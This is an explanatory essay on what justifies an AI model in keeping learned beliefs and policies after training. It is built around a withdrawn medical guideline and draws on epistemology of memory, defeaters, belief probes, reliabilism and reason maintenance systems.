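# Justifying the beliefs and policies an AI system keeps after training

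## What it means to justify a belief or policy after it has been learned

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and the justification of belief. Much of it concerns how people form beliefs, for example through perception, reasoning or what others tell them. The epistemology of memory concerns what justifies people in keeping a belief, often after they have forgotten where it came from.

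Trained AI systems raise the same question. A developer trains a large language model by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well and gives answers that human raters approve of. After training stops, the training documents and ratings are no longer used, but retained beliefs and learned policies remain. A retained belief is a belief-like state that a system keeps after the process that produced it has ended. "Belief-like" leaves open whether a model believes anything in the way a person does. A learned policy is a trained disposition to choose certain actions in certain situations.

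### A withdrawn guideline

Suppose a medical society publishes a clinical guideline that names drug A as the first treatment for condition C. A company trains a medical model on text that includes the guideline, and the model acquires the belief that A is the first treatment for C. Later in training, clinicians rate the model's answers and favour those that follow the guideline, so the model also acquires a policy of recommending A whenever a user describes a patient with C. Training ends and hospitals start using the model. Six months later, the society withdraws the guideline. The model's parameters do not change, so it keeps recommending A.

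Real guidelines change in a similar way. In 2025 the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for the drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this case among the clinical risks of outdated knowledge. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found that all eight language models they tested relied on outdated medical knowledge. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of old and new guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time and the superseded one 15.05%.

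A model may give an outdated answer because it never learned the new recommendation, rather than because it learned both and kept the old one. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. They suggest that newer recommendations are rarer in the training text.

A model can fail to apply a correction fully even when the correction is in its prompt. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the updated evidence for 1,709 real revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and worked it fully into its recommendation in 77.9%. Because the old recommendation was also in the prompt, that gap doesn't measure how much of the old belief survives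 in the parameters. For the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, only 5.9% of answers kept outdated content, and many of the other failures were omissions, such as a missing condition on who should get the treatment.

### Where a system keeps what it has learned

The claim about drug A could be stored in several places. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, divides a language model's memory into parameters, the context window and external stores. The context window holds the text available to the model while it answers, such as the user's question and any document pasted in. An external store might be a file of notes that the system writes after one consultation and rereads at the next, or a database of guidelines that it searches before answering.

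The effect of withdrawing the guideline depends on where the claim is stored. A database entry can carry its publisher, date and version, so an engineer can find it and delete it. Notes that the system wrote while the guideline was in force are harder to clean up, unless each note names the guideline as its source. A claim that is only in the context disappears when the session ends. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these mechanisms, rates external stores strongest for tracing where an item came from and for logging its deletion, and memory inside the model weakest for auditing and deletion. These ratings are a comparative judgement from the literature rather than a measurement, but the way training works explains most of them.

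Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, set out the standard objective. Given documents x₁, …, xₘ, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

log P(x₁; θ) + log P(x₂; θ) + … + log P(xₘ; θ),

where P(xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the text of document i. Unless a document's own text happens to name its source, nothing in the sum refers to it. Every document also adjusts the same shared parameters. The guideline, a textbook chapter that repeats it and a forum post that mentions it all make "drug A" more probable after a description of C, and what remains is a single tendency with no list of contributors. The model may also have learned that a certain society recommends A. That is one more claim about the world, though, and not a record of what produced the belief.

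Developers can instead train a model to cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa and colleagues did this by inserting an identifier into each document's text and then teaching the model to cite it. The method had reasonable success on a corpus of fictitious biographies in which each fact came from one document. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. They generated extra training text that links facts to titles in both directions, which raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over appending a title to each document. Both methods need a specially prepared corpus. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models without such training invented 86% or more of the references they gave, although those studies date from 2023 and 2024.

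### Being justified and showing it

In epistemology, to call a belief "justified" is to approve of it in a specific way. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, Alston (1985) describes a justified belief as one that rates highly relative to the aim of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones across a large body of beliefs. The body has to be large because a believer could otherwise meet the aim by believing only what is obvious. A belief may be useful or take few resources to keep and still lack justification in this sense. Policies are neither true nor false, so "justified" must have a broader meaning for them, covering whatever makes it proper to keep using a policy.

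Acquiring the belief about drug A was presumably justified, since the guideline was in force and came from a competent body. Whether keeping it is justified after the withdrawal is a separate question, because a belief with a respectable origin can become outdated, and a belief that the model took from an advertisement might later gain the support of a good trial. A third question is whether anyone can show that keeping it is justified. The company might be able to if it archived its training data and followed the guideline's later history, but a hospital that rents access to the model probably could not.

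Alston distinguishes the state of being justified from the activity of showing that one is justified. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has not proved it to anyone. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, likewise leaves open whether a person with a justified belief can state the justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* sets out a reading of lost evidence that this distinction suggests, on which a believer who has forgotten her grounds may have lost only the ability to show that she is justified.

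Leite (2004) disagrees in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, arguing that being justified in a belief is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend it adequately when someone asks. If a man makes a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly fail to support it and has no answer when others point this out, he should give up the claim or find better reasons. On Leite's account, people who state their reasons are often committing themselves to certain grounds for the belief rather than reporting what caused it.

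Neither account fits a language model well. The model can nearly always produce some defence of drug A on request. If that defence is meant to report what caused the belief, the model normally has no record of the cause to draw on. If it is meant as a commitment, something has to hold the model to it in the next conversation, and giving a reason does not change the model's parameters.

### Internalism, externalism and defeaters

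Philosophers also disagree about which facts can bear on justification. Internalists hold that if two thinkers are exactly alike internally, the same beliefs are justified for both. Externalists deny this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of a person who believes there are boxes in her basement. On the internalist view, she keeps her justification even if a neighbour has stolen them without her knowledge. For an externalist, her justification may depend on whether the boxes are still there, or on whether her way of forming and keeping such beliefs tends to produce true ones.

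Suppose two copies of the medical model have identical parameters and identical text in the context, but one runs in a world where the guideline stands and the other in a world where the society has withdrawn it. If models can be justified at all, an internalist must judge both equally justified about drug A, but an externalist need not. It is less clear what counts as internal to a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, some internalists count a thinker's whole mental life and others only what the thinker can reach by reflection. Epistemologists count the acidity of the blood as external, even though it is inside the body. A single parameter seems more like blood acidity than like a thought, so it may count as external too.

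The philosopher Laurence BonJour illustrates the internalist objection to externalism with Norman, a clairvoyant. Norman's power is completely reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it. One day it gives him the true belief that the President is in New York, and BonJour expects readers to find this belief unjustified. Amia Srinivasan answers with Nour, a young woman who leaves a dinner correctly convinced that her host is racist. Nour has picked up on subtle cues that she cannot identify, and Srinivasan counts her belief as knowledge. A medical model with an excellent record but no recoverable reasons resembles both characters, so people's intuitions about it are likely to divide in the same way.

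A belief can also lose its justification. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath distinguishes losing it by forgetting from losing it by defeat, where the original ground remains but no longer justifies the belief. Information that defeats a justification is called a defeater, and John Pollock distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the belief itself, as when a new trial finds that patients with C do worse on A than on drug B. An undercutting defeater counts against the grounds for the belief, as when the society discovers that the main trial behind its guideline used unreliable data. A may still be the best treatment after that discovery, but the guideline is no longer a reason to think so. If the society withdraws the guideline without explanation, the withdrawal is closer to an undercutting defeater than to a rebutting one.

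Most internalists would say that a defeater must also be accessible to the believer. As long as the withdrawal notice is on the society's website but not in the model's parameters or context, an internalist has no ground for saying that the model's belief has lost its justification, though an externalist may say that it has. Either way, a hospital pharmacist who has read the notice has a defeater for her own trust in the model's advice.

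### Three problems about memory

Human memory gives rise to three difficulties for theories of justification, and each has a counterpart in the example.

People routinely keep beliefs after forgetting their grounds for them, which raises the problem of forgotten evidence. A man may know Fred's name but not recall whether Fred or a friend told him. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, describes someone who hears from a renowned biologist that frogs have three livers and years later remembers only the claim. The belief still seems rational, though nothing seems to support it now. Schwarz reports the reply that if a person generally forms such beliefs on good evidence, having the belief is itself evidence that good evidence once existed. The problem is usually credited to Gilbert Harman, who used cases of forgotten reasons to argue against requiring believers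 to keep track of their reasons.

In the example, the model believes that A is the first treatment for C but has no record that the guideline produced this belief. The word "forgotten" is slightly too generous to the model, because it implies that the model once treated the guideline as a reason, as the man once did with Fred's word. The model may only ever have treated the guideline as text to predict.

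People also forget reasons against a belief, which creates the problem of forgotten defeat. In one example, a woman sees what look like boxes in her basement in the morning. Her husband later tells her that the children have since taken them outside to build a fort, but she forgets this and still believes the boxes are downstairs. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that forgetting what he said could make her belief justified again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this problem affects more theories than forgotten evidence does, because even philosophers who deny that evidence is what justifies a belief usually grant that evidence can defeat one.

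The medical model can lose a defeater within minutes. If a doctor pastes the withdrawal notice into a conversation, the model correctly stops recommending A. But after the conversation closes, the next doctor gets the old advice from the same parameters unless the system has saved the notice somewhere else. In a variant, the believer never had a good reason for the belief and has forgotten that they lacked one. Similarly, a model may have learned a claim from a sales leaflet, with nothing in its parameters to distinguish that claim from one learned from a guideline.

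The problem of stored beliefs arises even when nothing has been forgotten. At any moment, a person is thinking about almost none of what she believes. Someone asleep still believes that Plato taught Aristotle, and the belief seems as justified as when she was lecturing on it, yet nothing in her present experience supports it. The model is in a similar position when it is answering a question about a broken wrist, or when its parameters are stored unused on a disk. Whatever justifies its belief about drug A at that moment must lie outside the context.

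This parallel assumes that there is a stored item to ask about. In the twentieth century, psychologists largely gave up the philosophers' old picture of memory as a storehouse and came to treat recollection as reconstructing the past. A language model also computes its answer afresh each time, and Guan and colleagues found that answers fluctuated irregularly when they asked about guidelines from neighbouring years. It may be more accurate to say that the model has a disposition to answer "drug A" than that it has a stored sentence. The disposition to recommend A is even closer to procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, so an account of what justifies the belief may not apply to the policy.

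### Five positions on keeping a belief

Philosophers and AI researchers have five main views on what, if anything, justifies keeping the belief about drug A. One is that only people can be justified, so the question is whether the company, the hospital and the doctor are justified in relying on the model. Supporters of reason maintenance hold that a system should store each belief with its reasons and withdraw the belief when those reasons fail. According to preservationism, a belief that was justified when the system formed it stays justified while memory keeps it, unless a defeater arises. Epistemic conservatives hold that having a belief gives the system some justification for keeping it, unless there is a defeater. On the present-state view, justification depends only on what the system has now, not on the belief's history.

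## The view that only people, not the model, can be justified

On this view, a trained model is an instrument that carries information, as a dictionary does. Its belief about drug A, like a dictionary entry, is neither justified nor unjustified. Only the people who rely on the model need a justification.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) offer a comparison that supports this view in *Are Language Models Rational?* A walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. People may likewise learn things from a language model that knows nothing. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) quote a similar remark by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who accepts that a model "stores" knowledge as an encyclopedia does but considers it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" where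 Burundi is. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models reliably pass on information whose grounds people worked out beforehand, but that the models have no reflective grasp of those grounds.

The view can easily explain the case of the withdrawn guideline. A formulary printed the year before the withdrawal is out of date, and a pharmacist who still relies on it may be careless, but we would not call the book irrational. However, these comparisons show only that carrying information is not enough for belief, and they leave open whether a language model does more than carry information.

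### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues give an argument that does not depend on the comparisons. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but point out that a state can represent something without being a belief. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake if she is not, while someone who only imagines it has not. Each type of state has a standard of correctness that it must meet to be free of defect, and for belief that standard is truth.

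Pre-training trains a model only to predict text. If a model has had no further training, its internal states work as they should when they help with that prediction. A false but simple picture of the world might help more than a true one, and it would not be defective for being false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model's states are not beliefs, even if they amount to a world model.

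But most people use models that have had further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, whose scores guide changes to the first. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states come to serve truthfulness as well as prediction. Truth can then become part of the standard of correctness for those states, and the states can be beliefs. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a camera that makes a model responsive to its surroundings, or training text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. On this account, the instrument view is right about pre-trained models but may be wrong about the medical model in the example.

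Rewarding truthful answers may not make a model aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues note that raters reward what they believe to be true. While the guideline was in force, "A is the first treatment for C" was both correct and what clinicians approved of, so every rating fitted both standards and the ratings cannot settle which one the model's state acquired. After the guideline's withdrawal, the state is defective if its standard is truth, but not if its standard is the approval of clinicians at the time of training.

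One reply is that children also learn from adults who correct them by the adults' own beliefs, and children still end up with beliefs. That seems right, but children keep checking what they were taught against the world, while the medical model's parameters stay fixed after training.

A second difficulty is that a truth-directed purpose is not enough to make a representation a belief. Dictionary entries have such a purpose, since lexicographers write them to state correctly what words mean, and a false entry is defective because it is false. But dictionaries do not have beliefs. Whether a state is a belief must also depend on what it does inside the system.

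The claim that pre-trained models lack beliefs also faces an objection from the other side. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a system's training goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in many domains as a by-product. A model that only predicts text might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that tracking the truth as a means to another goal is different from having truth as a standard. But if being selected for another goal prevents a state from counting as a belief, it is hard to see why human beliefs should count.

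### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore examine the state rather than the training that produced it. They propose four conditions that a state can meet to varying degrees. They usually use a probe, a small separate model that takes numbers from inside the language model as it processes a sentence and uses them to estimate whether the language model represents the sentence as true.

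The first condition, accuracy, is that the state should mostly be right about settled matters that the model is in a position to know. Suppose a probe finds a state that tracks how often a claim appears online. That state would often be wrong on a test set with enough popular myths, so it would fail this condition.

Coherence requires that the state's true and false labels be consistent across negation, combination and rewording. A state fails this requirement if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects. If one direction in the model's internal space separates true from false sentences about cities, and an almost perpendicular direction does so for plants, there is no single state to read. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence of such a failure,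 citing Marks and Tegmark's 2023 finding that the direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, since better tools might find a common pattern where simple probes don't.

The last condition is that the model must use the state when it produces its answers. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate a failure with a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man makes good forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. His forecasts are accurate and derived from the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares on his own predictions. A probe can likewise extract accurate verdicts that play no part in the model's own processing. A researcher can test for use by altering the state and checking whether the answers change. If shifting the model's state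 for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper in the rain, the model was probably using that state.

The dictionary fails the use condition because it does nothing with its entries. But none of the four conditions concerns justification. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs better explain a model's success. They also leave open whether a belief-like state must be stable over time. The state behind "drug A" could meet all four conditions both when training ended and after the withdrawal, because one outdated claim would hardly affect accuracy over thousands of settled facts.

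*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) includes justification when it adapts definitions of knowledge to language models. On one of its definitions, a model's true belief is justified if the model or its inference is partly interpretable, so that some rationale is available, possibly through methods applied afterwards. A supporter of the instrument view could accept this and add that the rationale justifies the people who obtain it.

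### Attempts to read a model's beliefs

Early attempts to find such states went badly. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and got encouraging results on topics left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model released in 2023. Their probes classified scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the model layer. On negated scientific statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes with the positive scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

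They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. The probe reads a sentence and its negation and gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests it ranged from 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe assigned an average probability of 0.968 to positive sentences and 0.035 to negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the formula as well as detecting truth does.

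More varied training sentences could remove that particular error, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem, which is that the formula cannot separate a probe for "true" from a probe for "true and commonly believed". In both cases, the probability that a sentence has the property and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1. Labelled examples don't fully solve this, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth is already settled. For drug A, a probe that had learned "stated in authoritative guidelines at the time of training" would have looked like a truth probe until the guideline was withdrawn.

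These results come from one 2023 model and two ways of training probes. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether models have beliefs, and they do not take these results as evidence that models lack them.

Hofweber and colleagues avoid looking inside the model. They define its credence in a claim p from its answers to "Is it the case that p?":

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

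where as(p) is the total probability of answers that assent, such as "yes" or "sure", and ds(p) that of answers that dissent. If the medical model gives 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.75. The measure is easy to apply before and after a guideline changes. It cannot settle whether the model is an instrument, though, since it also yields a number for pre-trained models, which in their view have no beliefs. They restrict it to models that do not answer contrary to what they believe.

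### What continued reliance requires

The doctor needs a reason to trust the model however that question is settled. If the instrument view is right, the only remaining problem of retention is whether the people who keep a model in service are justified in continuing to rely on it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed an account of such reliance for computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check. Their computational reliabilism adapts Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield truths. A researcher is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. They borrow Goldman's example of a reliable espresso machine. If it made a good cup today and is still available tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

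Unchanged parameters may not be enough reason to keep an old model, because a medical answer is good only if it fits current medicine, which can change. Durán and Formanek also ask for more than Goldman does. Someone who considers a checking procedure reliable must have reasons for thinking so, and must review those reasons as the sources of reliability change. A hospital with no grounds for thinking its model is reliable does not meet this demand, even if the model is reliable.

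*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the signs of reliability into technical performance, connection to established science, and acceptance by the relevant communities after testing and debate. Durán insists on the last two because high accuracy can mislead. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported about 95% accuracy for a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Durán thinks nobody is justified in believing the network's classifications, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that it left out. When the medical society withdraws its guideline, the model's software still runs correctly, but the model's advice on C loses both the society's endorsement and a connection to established science.

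A system that has been reliable in one setting may also be unreliable in another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which succeeded on the US market but matched local clinicians' best diagnoses in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Durán discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused software that had worked on Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its horizontal velocity had exceeded the largest number that part of the software could store.

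An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a hospital asks the medical model 10,000 questions a month, and it answers 9,500 correctly, including all 40 about the first treatment for C. If the withdrawal makes those 40 answers wrong, accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.6%. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that errors too rare to affect the statistics can still be so serious that the system can no longer be called reliable. Durán accepts the challenge and traces such errors to a sign of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For the hospital, the missing sign would be a check on whether the guidelines behind the model's advice are still in force.

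*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), the most recent version of the account, narrows the unit of assessment to a person and an AI system working together on a specified task under a fixed procedure. If the pair has made fewer errors than either would alone, that record is one piece of evidence that the joint process is reliable. But people can compile the record only once they know the right answers, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that existing work does not cover how well such an advantage lasts when the data or the people change. A hospital that assesses "choosing a first treatment for C" separately would notice the problem that the monthly average hides. It would also have to discard last year's scores for that task, because they are based on answers that no longer hold.

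On this account, someone who keeps using an old model needs current evidence for each task that matters, and should stop relying on it for C even if it remains excellent at other tasks. The hospital can gather much of this evidence by testing the model's answers on recent cases, without examining its internals. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* likewise holds that those responsible for a computational system cannot simply assume its results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences.

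The instrument view is harder to apply when no person decides whether to use a stored claim. If the medical system writes "A is the first treatment for C" in its notes and rereads them at the next consultation, no doctor has decided to rely on that entry. A defender of the view can hold the company responsible for letting the system reuse its notes. To justify that decision, the company would need some way to remove a note once the guideline it was based on no longer applies.

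## The view that a belief may be kept only while its reasons are kept

A company can remove an outdated note from its medical system more easily if the system recorded a reason for the note when writing it. According to the foundations theory, a believer should hold a belief if and only if they still have a satisfactory reason for it, so keeping a belief has to meet the same standard as acquiring it. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that the theory divides beliefs into two classes. Basic beliefs need no support from other beliefs. All other beliefs are derived, and a believer may hold a derived belief only if at least one noncircular argument leads to it from basic beliefs. If a belief has two independent reasons, the believer can keep it when one fails but must give it up when both do.

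The theory is most convincing when a source turns out to be bad. If the guideline was the only reason to believe that A is the first treatment for C, nothing supports that belief once the society withdraws the guideline. The same is true of anything the hospital inferred from that belief, such as how much of the drug to order. Even opponents of the theory accept this in clear cases. In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Peter Gärdenfors (1992) agrees that people who discover that a measuring instrument is malfunctioning must give up the beliefs whose reasons have turned out to be invalid. They can do this only if they know which beliefs came from that instrument.

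### How a reason maintenance system works

In 1979 Doyle published a program that keeps such records. He called it a truth maintenance system, but later considered "reason maintenance system" a less deceptive name (Doyle 1983). The program only works out which conclusions still have support, and cannot check whether a claim is true.

The program works alongside a larger reasoning program, which draws inferences and reports each one to it. It stores two kinds of element, nodes and reasons. A node represents a piece of information, such as a claim, a rule or a database entry. A reason has the form

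(I, O, c),

where c is the node that the reason supports, I is a set of nodes called the in-list and O is a set called the out-list. At any time each node is either "in", meaning that the system believes it, or "out", meaning that it does not. A node that is out need not be one that the system believes to be false. A reason is valid when every node in its in-list is in and every node in its out-list is out. If both lists are empty, the reason is always valid and c is a premise.

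Whenever the reasoning program adds or deletes a reason, the maintenance system relabels the nodes. The new labels must meet two conditions:

1. If a reason is valid, the node it supports is in.
2. If a node is in, a noncircular chain of valid reasons leads to it.

The second condition prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the system has inferred "most doctors prescribe A for C" from "A is the first treatment for C", and has also recorded the reverse inference. Without the second condition, each claim could keep the other in after the guideline was removed. The condition ensures that both go out unless one has support from elsewhere.

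Some sets of reasons allow more than one labelling. If p is in when q is out, and q is in when p is out, either node could be the one that is in. The system then looks for the labelling closest to the previous one. Doyle's program only approximates this, because finding the closest labelling takes too long.

### The withdrawn guideline as a worked example

Suppose the medical system has the following nodes:

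- G: The society published a guideline naming A as the first treatment for C.
- W: The society has withdrawn that guideline.
- F: A is the first treatment for C.
- K: A can harm the kidneys.
- S: The hospital pharmacy should stock A for patients with C.
- T: Patients starting treatment for C need a kidney test.

G and K are premises. The system has also recorded three inferences:

- ({G}, {W}, F)
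- ({F}, {}, S)
- ({F, K}, {}, T)

Nobody has reported a withdrawal, so W has no reason and is out. G is in, so the reason for F is valid and F comes in, followed by S and T.

When the society withdraws the guideline, an engineer enters W as a premise, so W comes in. The reason for F has W in its out-list, so that reason becomes invalid. F has no other reason and goes out, and so do S and T, which had no other support. G stays in because the society did publish the guideline, and K stays in because the withdrawal has no bearing on what A does to the kidneys.

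Later, an independent trial finds that A is the most effective treatment for C. The engineer enters this result as a premise, E, and adds the reason ({E}, {D}, F), where D is the claim that the trial's data are unreliable. D is out, so F comes back in. S and T come back in too. The system kept the inferences that led to them, so it doesn't need to draw them again.

| Node | Guideline in force | After the withdrawal | After the trial |
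|---|---|---|---|
| G: guideline published | in | in | in |
| W: guideline withdrawn | out | in | in |
| K: A can harm the kidneys | in | in | in |
| E: trial favours A | out | out | in |
| D: trial data unreliable | out | out | out |
| F: A is the first treatment | in | out | in |
| S: stock A | in | out | in |
| T: test the kidneys | in | out | in |

If the engineer had recorded the trial before the withdrawal, F would have stayed in throughout. This is the right result only if the trial is independent of the guideline. A textbook chapter that merely repeats the guideline might look like a second source, and if the system stored it as a premise, F would wrongly stay in after the withdrawal. Someone also has to enter the withdrawal, because W is out by default. A hospital that never checks the society's website would see no change.

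### Retraction after a contradiction

A reason maintenance system can sometimes correct itself without a withdrawal notice. Suppose nobody has entered W, but the hospital adds a premise that drug B is the first treatment for C. The maintenance system does not represent what its nodes mean, so the reasoning program has to mark this premise and F as contradictory. It does this with a contradiction node, which comes in when both claims are in.

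A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then traces the argument for the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it. An assumption here is a belief whose reason has an out-list, so the system holds it only while certain other nodes are out. F is an assumption because its reason requires W to be out, but the premise about drug B is not an assumption. The backtracker therefore gives W a new reason, based on the other beliefs behind the contradiction. This brings W in, which puts F out and removes the contradiction. In effect, the system has inferred that the society withdrew its guideline.

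That inference could be wrong. The backtracker never removes premises, so if someone had entered drug B by mistake, the system would drop a correct belief and keep the mistaken one. If the claim about B had also been an assumption, the backtracker would have had to select one of the two to defeat. If neither had been an assumption, it would have left the contradiction in place. Doyle therefore rejects the common description of his program as keeping beliefs consistent.

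Assumption-based systems avoid this kind of retraction. *An assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a system that tracks sets of assumptions as well as reasons. Each claim has a label listing the sets of assumptions from which it follows. In the drug example, the label for F would contain "the guideline is still in force" and, separately, "the trial's data are reliable". This label doesn't have to change after the withdrawal. A doctor can ask what follows without the first assumption, and a historian can ask what followed with it. The system can therefore work with incompatible assumptions and switch between them without extra work. But computing the labels can take a lot of computation, since even 20 assumptions form more than a million possible sets. DeCoste (1991) developed a version that compresses labels to reduce this computation.

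### Harman's objection from lost reasons

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) against the foundations theory, which requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief for which they lack an adequate one (summarised in a review by Feldman, 1989). But people generally can't remember their justifications, and Harman thinks they shouldn't try to, because they would clutter their minds with information they don't need. The theory therefore has the implausible result that people should abandon most of their beliefs. Harman holds instead that a person should give up a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it are no good.

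Suppose a nurse learned from a medical society's guideline that A is the first treatment for C. Years later, she still knows this but can't say where she learned it. Under the foundations theory as Harman describes it, she should stop believing it even while the guideline is in force, which seems far too strict. But Harman's alternative may be too lenient once the society withdraws the guideline. If she reads the notice but doesn't remember that her belief came from that guideline, she doesn't believe her reasons were bad, so she is allowed to keep the belief.

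Harman was aware of this consequence. He cites experiments in which people often kept a belief after its original evidence had been completely discredited, and takes them to show that people do not keep track of what supports what. In some of these, called debriefing experiments, researchers give participants false evidence and later tell them that it was false. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the intuition that participants who go on believing are irrational, but does not rely on the foundations theory. It argues that debriefed participants have learned that their reasons for the belief were bad, so by Harman's own standard they should give it up. This argument works if participants can connect the debriefing with the belief, but the nurse cannot do so, and neither can a language model that has no record of where its claim about A came from. Even Harman's more lenient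 rule therefore needs some record of sources to deal with withdrawn ones.

Feldman instead replies that people who lose their original justification often gain a new one. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected this one, which gave him a current reason to hold it. By contrast, he considers his belief that it will be sunny at next Sunday's picnic unjustified if he has neither a forecast nor any such general reason. The foundations theory can accept both verdicts if it requires a satisfactory current reason instead of the original one. The nurse can then keep her belief if her medical knowledge is generally accurate and up to date.

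Feldman also complains that Harman never makes clear what goal his claims about how people ought to reason are meant to serve. The goal matters for the argument from clutter because forgetting sources may be sensible when memory is limited, but it does not make the remaining beliefs more likely to be true. The benefits of avoiding clutter can therefore at most excuse someone for not having kept a record.

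### Gärdenfors and Doyle on the cost of keeping reasons

Gärdenfors also argues that keeping track of sources isn't worth the effort. Doyle reports that Gärdenfors thinks people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody kept records. Gärdenfors prefers the AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose formal rules require a believer to change their beliefs as little as possible. The theory ranks beliefs by how "entrenched" they are to determine which ones to give up first.

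Gärdenfors suggests that this ranking already contains much of the information that stored reasons provide. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. They then give up the belief that it is raining. Whether they should also give up the belief about the hat depends on how they rank two other claims:

- Oscar wears his hat only if it rains.
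- If it is not raining, Oscar wears his hat.

The belief about the hat is given up if the first is more entrenched and kept if the second is. The ranking can thus represent rain as Oscar's reason for wearing the hat without any separate record.

Doyle replies that nobody has found a satisfactory way to recover reasons from such a ranking. The best proposal he discusses counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. This fails when a belief has two independent reasons. Once the system has both a guideline in force and a trial that favours A, giving up either one leaves F in place, so the proposal counts neither as a reason for F, although each clearly is one. The proposal also allows circular reasons.

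Doyle finds no support in Gärdenfors's work for the claim about how much computation reasons require. When no reason has an out-list, the time needed for relabelling grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, so ten times as many beliefs could take a thousand times as long. In practice it usually takes much less. With out-lists, the time grows exponentially at worst, but so does the time needed to revise beliefs by a fixed entrenchment ranking. If the ranking is supposed to contain all the information about reasons, it must also change whenever the reasons do, and updating it would then take about as much computation as updating the reasons themselves.

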